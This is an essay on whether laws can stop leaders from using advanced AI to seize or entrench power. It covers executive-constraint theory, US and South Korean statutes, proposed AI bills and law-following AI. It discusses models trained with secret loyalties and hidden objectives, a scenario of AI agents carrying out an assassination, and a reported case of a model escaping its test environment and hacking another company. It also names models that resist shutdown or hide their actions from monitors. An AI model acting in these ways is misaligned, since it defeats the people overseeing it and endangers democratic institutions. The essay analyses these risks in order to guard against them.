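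Thomas Hobbes thought in 1651 that a sovereign could not bind itself by law, because whoever can repeal a law can escape it. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) compares the problem to that of Ulysses, who needed ropes and a mast to resist the Sirens, and looks for what restrains a government in the same way. Pointing to courts, as most lawyers would, does not explain why, in a phrase Levinson takes from Matthew Stephenson, "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels".

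### The case that law doesn't bind presidents

In *The Executive Unbound*, Posner and Vermeule (2011) argue that law mostly doesn't constrain the executive, at least in the United States. As Huq (2012) explains their reasoning in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, Congress and the courts learn about events late and act slowly. In a crisis, legislators give the executive broad new powers, and judges defer to people who know more than they do. Statutes meant to discipline the executive contain so many exceptions that they hardly constrain it. For example, court orders accounted for less than 4% of the releases from the Guantánamo Bay prison.

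Posner and Vermeule think politics still restrains presidents, because presidents want to be re-elected, need the public to trust them, and care about their legacy even in a second term. Harvard Law School's *New book by Vermeule and Posner* quotes Vermeule's prediction that Congress and the courts will become "marginal actors" without the country sliding into Caesarism.

If they are right, a statute against self-coups would achieve little, and stopping self-coups would be up to voters. The one check they still trust therefore depends on the public being able to find out what the president is doing and vote the president out, and a president with much better AI than anyone else could interfere with both. So advanced AI may undermine their reassurance about politics without resolving their doubts about law.

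Huq's main objection rests on an example from September 2008. As the financial system was collapsing, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson knelt before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi to beg Congress to act. The executive had the expertise and the emergency, which on Posner and Vermeule's account should have been enough. Congress also used conditions on spending bills to stop President Obama from emptying Guantánamo. Huq thinks law and politics work together, because a statute lets a president's opponents point to a definite breach and gives them a procedure to use, and political rivalry gives them a reason to use it.

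Posner and Vermeule can reply that Congress gave Paulson most of what he wanted. Still, Huq's version fits South Korea's failed self-coup better, because the legal vote and the resistance on the ground both mattered there. But Huq suspects that law and politics combine in this way less often than they used to.

### Why some limits have lasted

The best-known case of a ruler accepting lasting limits is England after 1688. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) first describes how badly earlier kings treated their creditors. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. They got their money back in 1628.

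After the revolution of 1688, only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it gained the right to audit spending. The king could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government wanted to borrow so much because it was at war with France, and lenders were willing because they evidently believed the new limits on the king would last.

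North and Weingast give two reasons why the Crown kept to the arrangement. Parliament's side had already removed two kings, so the threat to remove a third was credible. The new king also got enough tax revenue in return to fight France.

Both reasons depended on the Crown lacking a standing army and enough revenue of its own. North and Weingast think the original uprising against the Stuarts would probably have failed if England's kings had had a standing army to crush it, as the kings of France and Spain did. AI could give a government both an army that doesn't need persuading and revenue that doesn't depend on ordinary taxpayers.

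Parliament could have abused its new power as the kings had. One reason it didn't is that reformers had dismantled the royal administrative machinery in 1641, and many groups would have opposed rebuilding even a small version because it could grow. Similarly, it may be easier to stop a government from acquiring AI that obeys one person than to restrict how the government uses that AI afterwards.

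*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) turns the English story into a general model in which a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. A ruler who robs one group survives if only that group resists, but falls if both do. The groups would benefit from defending each other, but they disagree about what counts as an abuse, and neither wants to resist alone. A clear constitutional rule helps because everyone can see when the ruler has broken it and expects the others to react. Limits last when the ruler expects this reaction and so finds it safer to obey.

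Citizens can only coordinate against a violation they can see, and a secret loyalty in a military AI system is much harder to recognise than troops at a parliament building. The coordination model also assumes that a ruler will fall if both groups oppose them, which would no longer be true if AI systems could do the work of both groups.

Levinson adds that politicians keep to rules when they expect to face each other again. A party that loses an election accepts the result partly because it hopes to win the next one, and parties that expect to alternate in office may protect independent courts for the same reason. People and organisations also adapt to existing institutions and then defend them. But this cooperation depends on continued competition. If one side believes that AI could let it win permanently, it no longer has to fear what its rivals would do in power.

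In a reply to Levinson, the law professor Josh Chafetz argues that these explanations leave out conscience, since some people obey a constitution because they think they ought to. Such people would be an obstacle to a coup only as long as its leaders needed their help.

### Limits as insurance

Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) explains why politicians would create a strong court. A party that expects to lose office wants a court that can protect it from the winners, so it accepts limits on its own power as a kind of insurance. Ginsburg compared Taiwan, Mongolia and South Korea. Taiwan's dominant party had little to fear from elections and allowed only a cautious court. In South Korea, the politicians who negotiated the 1987 constitution could not tell which of them would win, and they created the powerful Constitutional Court that removed President Yoon in 2025.

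A simple calculation shows how the argument applies to AI. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose an incumbent will keep office with probability *p*. Unchecked AI power is worth *G* to the incumbent if the incumbent holds it, and costs the incumbent *L* if rivals hold it. With limits in place, nobody has the power and both amounts are zero. The incumbent favours limits when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

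(1 − *p*)*L* > *pG*

Equivalently, *p* is below *L*/(*G* + *L*). If being persecuted by one's enemies is twice as bad as persecuting them is good, so that *G* is 10 and *L* is 20, the threshold is 20/30, or two-thirds.

| Chance of keeping office | Expected gain | Expected loss | Favours limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| 60% | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Two-thirds | 6.7 | 6.7 | Indifferent |
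| 70% | 7 | 6 | No |
| 90% | 9 | 2 | No |

If the opposition has the same gains and losses, it also favours limits until its own chance of taking office passes two-thirds. Both sides therefore favour limits only while the incumbent's chance is between one-third and two-thirds, when neither can be confident of winning.

So far *p*, the incumbent's chance of staying in office, has been fixed, which is roughly right for a power such as control of a broadcasting regulator. But AI that can monitor opponents and tailor propaganda would itself raise *p*, so the incumbent's choice depends on the chance of staying in office with that power. A president with a 50% chance of winning favours limits. If unchecked AI would raise that chance to 70%, the same president opposes them, and at 90% the president would give up a great deal to avoid them.

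An incumbent who values office for its own sake stops supporting limits even sooner. Suppose holding office is worth an extra 30. With limits, a president with an even chance of winning expects 15. If removing the limits raises that chance to 60%, the president expects 24 from winning minus 8 from losing, or 16. The ten-point increase is enough to change the president's mind, although the table shows that it would not be without the extra value of office.

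Most legislators have less to gain from unchecked power than the leader does. A backbencher might gain only 2 if the leader had it but lose 20 if rivals did, which puts the threshold at 91%. The backbencher might also become a victim of the party's own leader. In Seoul, the list of people to locate for arrest included the head of Yoon's own party. Legislators may therefore keep supporting limits long after the leader has stopped, and this is probably the best hope for a law against AI-enabled power concentration.

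A party's insurance against losing power also has to work once its opponents take office. After losing the US election of 1800, the Federalists filled new judgeships with their supporters. As Levinson recounts, the incoming Republicans repealed the law that created the posts, began impeaching Federalist judges and frightened the Supreme Court into caution.

### Five laws that limited the executive

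Legislatures have several times passed laws to restrain presidents who misused force, surveillance or emergency powers. The results are mixed.

| Law | What prompted it | Who enforces it | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posse Comitatus Act, 1878 | Federal troops in the South after the Civil War | Prosecutors on paper; military lawyers and courts in practice | Mostly held, with wide exceptions |
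| War Powers Resolution, 1973 | Vietnam and the secret bombing of Cambodia | Congress | Presidents report to Congress but often avoid the time limit |
| National Emergencies Act, 1976 | Emergencies that had lasted for decades | Congress | Largely failed |
| FISA, 1978 | Spying on American activists and politicians | A special court | Held for 23 years, then secretly bypassed, then loosened |
| South Korea's Martial Law Act amendment, 2025 | Yoon's self-coup | The Assembly's speaker and the courts | Untested |

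The **Posse Comitatus Act**, which restricts the use of federal troops to enforce the law at home, is the oldest of these laws. Southern Democrats attached it to an army spending bill to get rid of the soldiers who had been protecting Black voters. Prosecutors have almost never used it, but generations of officers have learned to treat domestic policing as forbidden. The Supreme Court also cited the Act in December 2025, after Illinois sued, in a preliminary order that refused to let President Trump deploy the National Guard in the state.

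Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report it within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves. In 2011 President Obama continued air strikes on Libya past the deadline by arguing that they didn't amount to "hostilities". Judges have generally refused to hear lawmakers' complaints about such arguments. But the law's record may understate Congress's influence. Huq cites research showing that hearings and critical bills often affect how presidents conduct wars.

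The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both chambers that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes were unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, so in practice it needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber. In 2019 it voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and the emergency continued.

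FISA's rule that wiretaps need a court order held until 2001, when President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to bypass the court. In 2004 senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign, and Bush changed part of the programme. A newspaper revealed the programme in late 2005. It came under the court's supervision in 2007, but in 2008 Congress loosened the law and protected the telephone companies that had helped from lawsuits.

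South Korea acted fastest. A lawmaker introduced the **Martial Law Act amendment** 16 days after Yoon declared martial law, and the Assembly passed it on 3 July 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Attempts to Trample the National Assembly with Military Boots* (2025), the amendment forbids anyone to obstruct lawmakers during martial law, lets detained members attend the vote to end it, and requires the government to give the Assembly the minutes of the cabinet meeting. BBC's *South Korea revises martial law rules after political crisis* (2025) adds that soldiers and police may enter the building only with the speaker's approval. When the amendment passed, Yoon was on trial, his party was in disarray and his opponent Lee Jae Myung was president. Lee signed it on 22 July, according to International IDEA's *Republic of Korea* (2025).

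Six parties proposed a stronger reform, a constitutional amendment under which martial law would lapse at once if the Assembly rejected it or didn't approve it within 48 hours. Yoon's former party blocked the vote with a filibuster in May 2026 (Reuters, *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*, 2026). In July the Assembly's new speaker proposed trying constitutional reform again in 2027 (Ryu and Choi, *Korea's national assembly speaker proposes constitutional amendment on martial law*, 2026).

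The insurance argument predicts the opposite of what happened in Seoul. A party that had just won the presidency limited its own president, and the party out of power, which had most to fear, refused further protection. Legislators clearly consider more than their prospects of holding office. Perhaps Lee's party gave up little, because it had no plans to send troops into an Assembly it controlled. Yoon's party may have seen the amendment as condemning it, especially as the bill would also have honoured the victims of an earlier military regime in the constitution's preamble.

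### What the more durable laws had in common

All five laws were passed after an abuse became public. That helps explain why they passed, but not why some worked better than others, because the weak laws also followed scandals.

These laws differ most clearly in what happens if nobody acts. Under FISA and the Posse Comitatus Act, the wiretap or the deployment is illegal unless the executive gets permission. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president can declare an emergency without permission, and the declaration stands unless Congress has the votes to end it. The War Powers Resolution resembles the first two laws in that its clock runs automatically, but the president's own lawyers decide when the clock has started. South Korea's failed constitutional amendment would have made the 48-hour deadline automatic and easy to check.

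The more durable laws also gave someone outside the executive a reason and a way to object. Telephone companies want a court order before they tap a line because it protects them from lawsuits. Illinois could sue over troops on its streets. By contrast, judges usually refused to hear lawsuits that members of Congress brought over wars.

Finally, these laws depended on people inside the government taking them seriously. Everyone can see soldiers in a city, but FISA applies to secret work, and it failed for years until officials objected and someone talked to a reporter. A ban on secret or singular loyalties would apply to equally secret work, with fewer officials to object.

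Five laws are a small sample, and four of them come from one country. But a law on government AI would be hard to defend if it let a president act first and then required a two-thirds vote in Congress to stop the action.

### A new Congress and a promised veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. Before the election, President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). If he vetoed a separate bill to limit the president's use of AI, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Congress overrode a veto to pass the War Powers Resolution, but only when many Republicans turned against a president weakened by scandal.

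The insurance argument gives some reason for hope. Trump can't be elected again, and neither party can be sure of winning the presidency in 2028. Both might therefore accept limits on whoever takes office in January 2029, even if Republicans reject limits on the president they have now. Delaying the limits until then would leave two years uncovered, which could be a long time at the current pace of AI progress. This approach would also work only if both parties expected a fair election.

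Legislators mostly focus on other risks. The bills that Giella describes concern AI agents that escape control. One of them, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, would let three officials who serve the president (the homeland security secretary, the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence) intervene when an AI system causes harm. Even limits on companies are hard to pass. In September the Senate blocked a different bill that would only have required developers to include a way to shut down their systems.

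Enforcement has also become harder. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that the Supreme Court now lets the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. A new AI regulator might therefore not be independent in practice. Kornbluh proposes letting citizens and state attorneys general sue, and having default rules take effect automatically if an agency misses its deadlines. These proposals are about AI companies, but both resemble features that helped earlier laws restrain presidents.

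Congress also controls spending. The limits on Guantánamo transfers survived because they were part of bills that President Obama needed. The draft limits on military AI in the annual defence bill use the same method.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's government wants to agree common safeguards with other countries before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

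*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to notice problems and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve science and medicine and be kept from "bad actors".

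None of the four guardrails mentions misuse by governments. A model that carried out a president's coup exactly as ordered would meet the first one if "we" meant the president. Burnham says AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", and in September he argued that governments rather than technology companies should take the biggest decisions, according to Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*. This is a reasonable answer to company leaders who might seize power, but it doesn't help when an elected leader is the danger, as in Seoul. The third guardrail could help if the independent experts tested for secret loyalties and had access to the models that governments use.

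Even the present version faces opposition. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to create any new bodies to govern AI. The G20 can't compel its members, although Stan points out that national governments often cite the language it agrees on. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Politico, lists American reservations, China's ambitions and divisions within Burnham's government among the obstacles. Because the G20 works by consensus, a clause against leaders using AI to entrench themselves would need the consent of China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, whose leaders are already entrenched.

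Britain could pass laws binding its own government without waiting for anyone else. Hobbes's problem, that a sovereign can repeal any law that binds it, is more acute there than in the United States, because one Parliament can't stop the next from repealing its laws. But repeal requires a public vote in Parliament. Ministers must also face an election by August 2029, which gives them reason to fear what their successors might do without such limits.

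### One-party states

Most of these conditions are missing where one party rules. The Chinese Communist Party doesn't expect to lose an election, so *p* is close to 1 and it has nothing to insure against. Citizens can't easily coordinate, no independent court can refuse permission, and the press can't expose a secret programme.

Individual officials are less secure than the party, though, and they have sometimes wanted protection from their own leader. After Mao's purges, China's 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive terms. The National People's Congress abolished the limit in March 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay on as president. Senior officials might still see the danger in an army or police force whose AI obeyed only the general secretary. But they would have to act before one person became strong enough to punish them for proposing safeguards.

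### Could anyone bind a government from outside?

International agreements work best when a government wants something that others can withhold. Hungary needed the roughly €10 billion that the European Commission was withholding, and the Commission released it in December 2023 after the Hungarian government strengthened the independence of its courts. No outside body has similar leverage over the United States or China, and the two show little interest in binding each other. García Herrero (2026) judges in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that their September 2026 summit produced little beyond an "incident line" for AI emergencies.

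Verification would also be harder than with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could change whose instructions a model follows without moving any equipment. Other countries do control some of what an AI programme needs, such as Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch machines that equip them. They could in principle make sales conditional on safeguards against misuse, but doing so would risk their relations with a powerful customer, which in Taiwan's case is also its main protector.

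International courts can rule against a government but rely on that government to comply. Their judgments may be more useful in the way Weingast suggests, because citizens, officials and foreign governments can learn from a clear ruling that a leader has broken the rules when each is deciding whether to resist.

States and provinces are better placed, at least in federations. They have their own revenue, voters and lawyers, and Levinson describes how they can protect one another by tacitly agreeing to resist when the national government oversteps. They are also often run by the president's opponents, who have reason to want limits even if they don't see them as insurance. An American state can't tell the army how to use AI, but it can regulate companies within its borders. California, where several of the leading AI developers are based, could require them to test every model for hidden loyalties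 before anyone, including the federal government, received it. Companies might sue, and Congress could override the requirement, though it would have to do so in a recorded vote.

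## What would a law against it say, and could it backfire?

A California law requiring companies to test their models for hidden loyalties would have to specify what auditors look for, what access they get and who acts on the results. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) contains the fullest set of proposals of this kind. It recommends that developers adopt some measures, and that governments make those measures compulsory through purchasing terms and legislation. It also recommends that governments accept limits on themselves.

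### The main proposals

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Route it blocks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for legitimate government use of AI | Leaders, agencies and armed forces | Singular loyalty | The government can repeal or ignore them |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Developers | Secret loyalty | Auditors need deep access and good tools |
| Several independent suppliers for critical systems | Government buyers | Secret loyalty | Every supplier may obey the same president |
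| Strong AI for legislatures and courts | Developers, and the executive if it controls access | Exclusive access | More copies for spies to steal |
| Disclosure of the instructions models are trained to follow | Developers and agencies | Singular loyalty | A model may not behave as its instructions require |
| Whistleblower protection | Employers | Secret loyalty and exclusive access | Someone human has to know |

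Rules on government use of AI would restrain a head of government most directly. Forethought suggests that government AI should not serve partisan interests, and that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The second rule would be easier to check, because an inspector can count the drones under one commander, while people would disagree about what counts as partisan. The limit would be hard to set, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. A law could also require officers from two separate chains of command to approve any deployment near a parliament or court.

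An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data, so a statute should guarantee auditors access to both. A real audit would be harder, because the company might have hidden the loyalty using better AI than the auditors have.

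If an army buys AI from several suppliers, a secret loyalty that one company builds into its models can't compromise the whole army. The suppliers need to use separately developed models, since two contractors reselling the same model are effectively one supplier. This measure works against company leaders but not against a president who demands obedience from every supplier.

Forethought wants developers to share their capabilities with several independent groups so that no one group has exclusive access. A statute could require any developer that supplies a frontier model to the executive to offer it to the legislature and the courts at the same time. Forethought also wants developers to share information about how they use their computing power. Legislators could then see, for example, that a company was using a third of its computing power on a project nobody outside could identify, and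 ask about it.

A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers who report breaches of federal law or dangers to public safety or national security. But such protection becomes less useful as companies replace workers with AI. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive tells AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and no human ever finds out. Forethought therefore wants AI systems that do research to refuse such requests, and wants security strong enough to stop senior executives from bypassing the refusal.

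Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It plausibly replies that leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. It also argues that removing some safeguards, such as technically enforced terms of service, requires more than one party's consent. That depends on who runs the model. Once the Pentagon had Claude on its own systems, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

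### Law-following AI

Most of these measures rely on people watching an AI system from outside. Law-following AI would instead build the restraint into the system. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The article calls an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman".

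In one of the paper's scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate the challenger. The agents hack the challenger's self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers. Human soldiers would have a duty to disobey this order and would risk prison if they obeyed it, but AI henchmen would have neither reason to refuse.

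Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues instead expect AI to read statutes and judgments as lawyers do. The evidence was mixed when they wrote. On one benchmark, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82% of the time but recalled the rules correctly only 59% of the time. Models have improved quickly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 model earned several A+ grades. Deciding what AI should do with its legal skill is now a bigger obstacle than the skill itself.

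A law could place the duty on anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI agent. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure how strictly to regulate private companies. For sensitive government work, they want agents to pass a test of whether they obey the law before they start, because lawsuits afterwards are a weak deterrent. Suppose an AI prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden for violating constitutional rights, but an AI is not a "person" under the relevant statute, so there might be nobody to sue.

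The article also suggests ways to enforce the duty if testing fails. Courts could annul government decisions made by henchmen, and Congress could let victims sue the federal government. Engineers might design chips that run only certified agents, and Congress could then forbid agencies to use any other chips.

### Whose reading of the law counts?

An AI system can refuse illegal orders only if it has some way of deciding what is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several ways to do this without choosing one.

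The AI could use its own judgement, but it might reach a very unorthodox conclusion, and thousands of copies might act on it at once.

The AI could instead predict how a court would rule, which leaves the final decision to human judges. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge or obtaining a presidential pardon. A bigger problem is that many rules binding the executive never come before a court, so the AI would have few rulings to base its predictions on.

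The AI could also follow the president's interpretation of the law. American presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and they usually delegate this to the Justice Department. If the AI had to accept these interpretations, a president could make it obey almost any order by first having a lawyer write a memo saying the order was legal. If Congress told the AI to reject some of them, a court might find that Congress had intruded on the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open, and it may matter more than any of the technical questions.

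Giving courts the final decision could also concentrate power. A single district judge who could change how every law-following agent read a statute would have extraordinary influence over the government. The article suggests sending such disputes first to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

During South Korea's failed self-coup, AI that followed President Yoon's interpretation of the law would have sealed the National Assembly, while AI that predicted court rulings would probably have refused.

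Many orders are not clearly legal or illegal, and O'Keefe and colleagues don't think AI should refuse every order that might be illegal. One compromise would be a stricter rule for a short list of actions. For example, AI could refuse to detain legislators, close a court or interrupt an election unless a court had approved the action in advance.

### Where obeying the law is not enough

Law-following AI would not stop a majority from entrenching itself by changing the law. It might help the majority do so, because it would apply the new rules at once, without the delays and leaks that reluctant officials cause. The workshop's participants also worried about perfect enforcement. Legislators often pass rules without expecting officials to enforce them every time, and AI that always complied could make those rules much harsher.

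Existing law also permits some dangerous steps. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, and they agree to insert a secret loyalty because doing so isn't illegal. A specific ban on secret loyalties would close that gap. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues more broadly that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a system that reads everyone's public posts might threaten democracy, though one official reading one opponent's posts hardly would.

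### What developers already promise

Some developers have written their own rules about AI helping people seize power. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 has a short list of things the model must never do, whatever the instructions or arguments, including helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or societal control. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether that power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the person is acting openly.

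Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation power grabs have traditionally needed. It tells Claude to refuse to help with a power grab, even if Anthropic asks. It also acknowledges that laws may fail to prevent dangerous concentrations of power, or may change to allow them, so in principle it covers some lawful ways of entrenching power that law-following AI would not.

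OpenAI's equivalent is less direct. The late 2025 versions of its Model Spec prohibit using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or undermining participation in civic processes, and instruct the models not to break the law. These rules would cover many of the methods used in a coup, but they don't specifically prohibit seizing power. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but this covers the company's conduct and is not an instruction to its models.

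Such rules offer some protection against a rogue employee or a customer, but much less against the company's own leaders, who can rewrite the rules or train a different model without them. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company, though OpenAI had not intended it to.

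Publishing the rules still has some value, because a chief executive who wanted a loyal model would have to break a public commitment, and the engineers asked to help would know it. A law could also require developers to publish the rules for every model they use, including internal ones, and make it an offence to secretly train a model to break them. Outside auditors could then check each model's behaviour against the published rules.

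### Adding a coup to California's definition

Suppose California's legislature added one more act to the list in its definition of catastrophic risk, so that a model would also pose such a risk if it might do the following:

> give substantial help to anyone trying, by unlawful means, to take control of a government or to stop a legislature, court or election from functioning

The thresholds for deaths and damage would not apply to this item, because a bloodless coup would not meet them. The rest of the law would stay the same. How well the amendment works depends on who has the duty, what triggers it and who enforces it.

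The amendment would do some good against a company leader with secretly loyal models. The company would have to explain how it assesses the risk, and an engineer who found a hidden loyalty could report it without having to predict mass casualties. But the people writing the assessment would work for the leader plotting the coup. The trigger may also come too late, since an engineer could find the loyalty years before there was any sign of a coup. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but that would do little to deter someone who expected to control the government.

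A better law would forbid the secret loyalty itself, making it illegal for a developer to deliberately train a model to favour someone's interests while hiding this from the model's users. Independent auditors would check for this and report directly to the state, and a court could suspend sales of the model.

The law's duty, definition and enforcement would all fail against a president with a loyal AI bureaucracy. The duty falls on the developer, but a federal agency might adapt the model on its own. The president would claim that each order was lawful, and California's law excludes lawful federal activity. California's attorney general also has very little authority over federal agencies. If Congress passed the same definition, the US attorney general, who serves the president, would probably enforce it.

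This case needs a law that binds the agencies that buy the AI. Congress could forbid them to spend money on AI for policing, tax audits or personnel decisions until independent testers have confirmed that the AI refuses a set of unlawful orders. If the tests didn't take place, funding would stop automatically. States, suppliers and dismissed officials could sue an agency that ignored the ban.

A governing party could entrench itself lawfully by using AI to draw favourable electoral districts, draft new rules for broadcasters and choose sympathetic judges. It would vote for each step in the normal way. The amendment wouldn't apply, because the party would use no unlawful means. No developer would have done anything wrong, and any enforcer would answer to the party's majority or to judges it had chosen.

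The legislature could replace "unlawful" with "illegitimate" or "undemocratic", but then the definition would cover much of ordinary politics. A regulator appointed by the majority could decide that the opposition's campaign software was the real threat. Constitutional rules are better suited. For example, they could require a supermajority to change election law, or delay such changes until after the next election.

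| Case | Duty-holder | Trigger | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader with secretly loyal models | Right company, but the plotter runs it | May come too late | Independent, but with weak penalties |
| President with a loyal AI bureaucracy | Developer, not the agency | Fails if the orders seem lawful | Has little authority over the president, or serves the president |
| Majority that entrenches itself lawfully | Nobody | Never met | Answers to the majority |

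The amendment would still be worth making because it would take little effort and would protect whistleblowers. But it would mostly help against company leaders, who are probably not the greatest danger.

### Could oversight of companies strengthen the executive?

A government that can inspect, restrict and shut down AI companies may be able to stop a chief executive's coup, but it could also use those powers to carry out its own. The AI Kill Switch Act illustrates this trade-off. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after news of OpenAI's escaped model (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

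The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most expensive models and cut off individual users. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to do either after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a model resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

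A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime or face a fine of up to $20 million a day. No reply within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The secretary would have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

These powers would be useful against a model that really was out of control. They could also help with some secret loyalties, since a model that hid its actions from monitors would qualify as an incident. But a president could misuse them in at least two ways:

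- **Cutting off opponents.** The secretary could identify users who posed a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms, and order the company to suspend them. The response must be proportionate to the incident, but the secretary would judge that first. An opposition campaign that lost its AI tools a week before an election might not get a ruling in time.
- **Punishing refusal.** The bill's definition of losing control includes a model "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a high-stakes context. If an agency ordered a law-following model to do something illegal, a hostile secretary might treat the refusal as a loss of control.

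The bill's supporters can reply that the executive already has less targeted powers, such as the export controls it used against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Kill Switch Act at least specifies what counts as an incident and lets companies go to court.

That is a fair defence of having a statute, but not of every power in this one. Congress could let the secretary act immediately in an emergency but make the order lapse after a few days unless a judge approved it. It could also require the secretary to notify Congress promptly, remove the power to suspend users merely for risking a breach of terms, and state that refusing an unlawful order does not count as a loss of control. These changes would hinder the government little in a real emergency.

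### Vague terms and political opponents

A law against seizing power could become a tool for seizing it. Leaders often accuse their opponents of plotting against the state, and a broadly defined offence would give them legal grounds to raid an AI company or ban a rival's software. The risk is greatest where the government chooses the regulator and the courts are weak.

Precise wording reduces this danger. An auditor can look for evidence that a model hides whose interests it serves, and a court can examine that evidence, but nobody can test in the same way whether a model "threatens democracy". The law could also require the same audits of every frontier developer, so that officials couldn't audit only the companies they disliked. A narrow law would miss some harmful conduct, but if courts can apply it fairly, it is safer than a broad law that depends on the government's good faith.

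### Might a law start a race for power?

80,000 Hours fears that publicity about AI-enabled power concentration could start a scramble for power, and a bill would attract more attention than a research paper. A long delay before the law took effect could increase that risk, because anyone hoping to build a loyal AI workforce would know how long they had to do it.

But the idea is already public. Forethought has published detailed scenarios, and the people best placed to seize power with AI run AI companies or governments and have expert advisers. Staying silent would mostly keep legislators and the public, who have more reason to prevent the risk, from learning about it. Congress could reduce the danger by making simple measures, such as whistleblower protection and a ban on new secret loyalties, take effect immediately. It could also present audits as protection against both foreign spies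 and company leaders, which would be true and would not single out any politician.

### Could some concentration make people safer?

Rules that spread access to the most dangerous AI might prevent a coup but make another kind of catastrophe more likely. Keeping that AI in one project could reduce misuse by outsiders and the pressure to race.

This is a good reason to limit who can use the most dangerous capabilities, but a weaker reason to let one person control them. A few vetted laboratories could have access to a model's biological skills while auditors, judges and legislators from different parties oversaw how the laboratories and the developer used the model. Forethought similarly argues that governments should avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and should build in protections against a coup if they create one. Still, each additional overseer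 could leak secrets or delay an urgent decision.

### Banning superintelligence instead

A more radical law would ban building the AI that would make extreme concentration of power possible. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced such a bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

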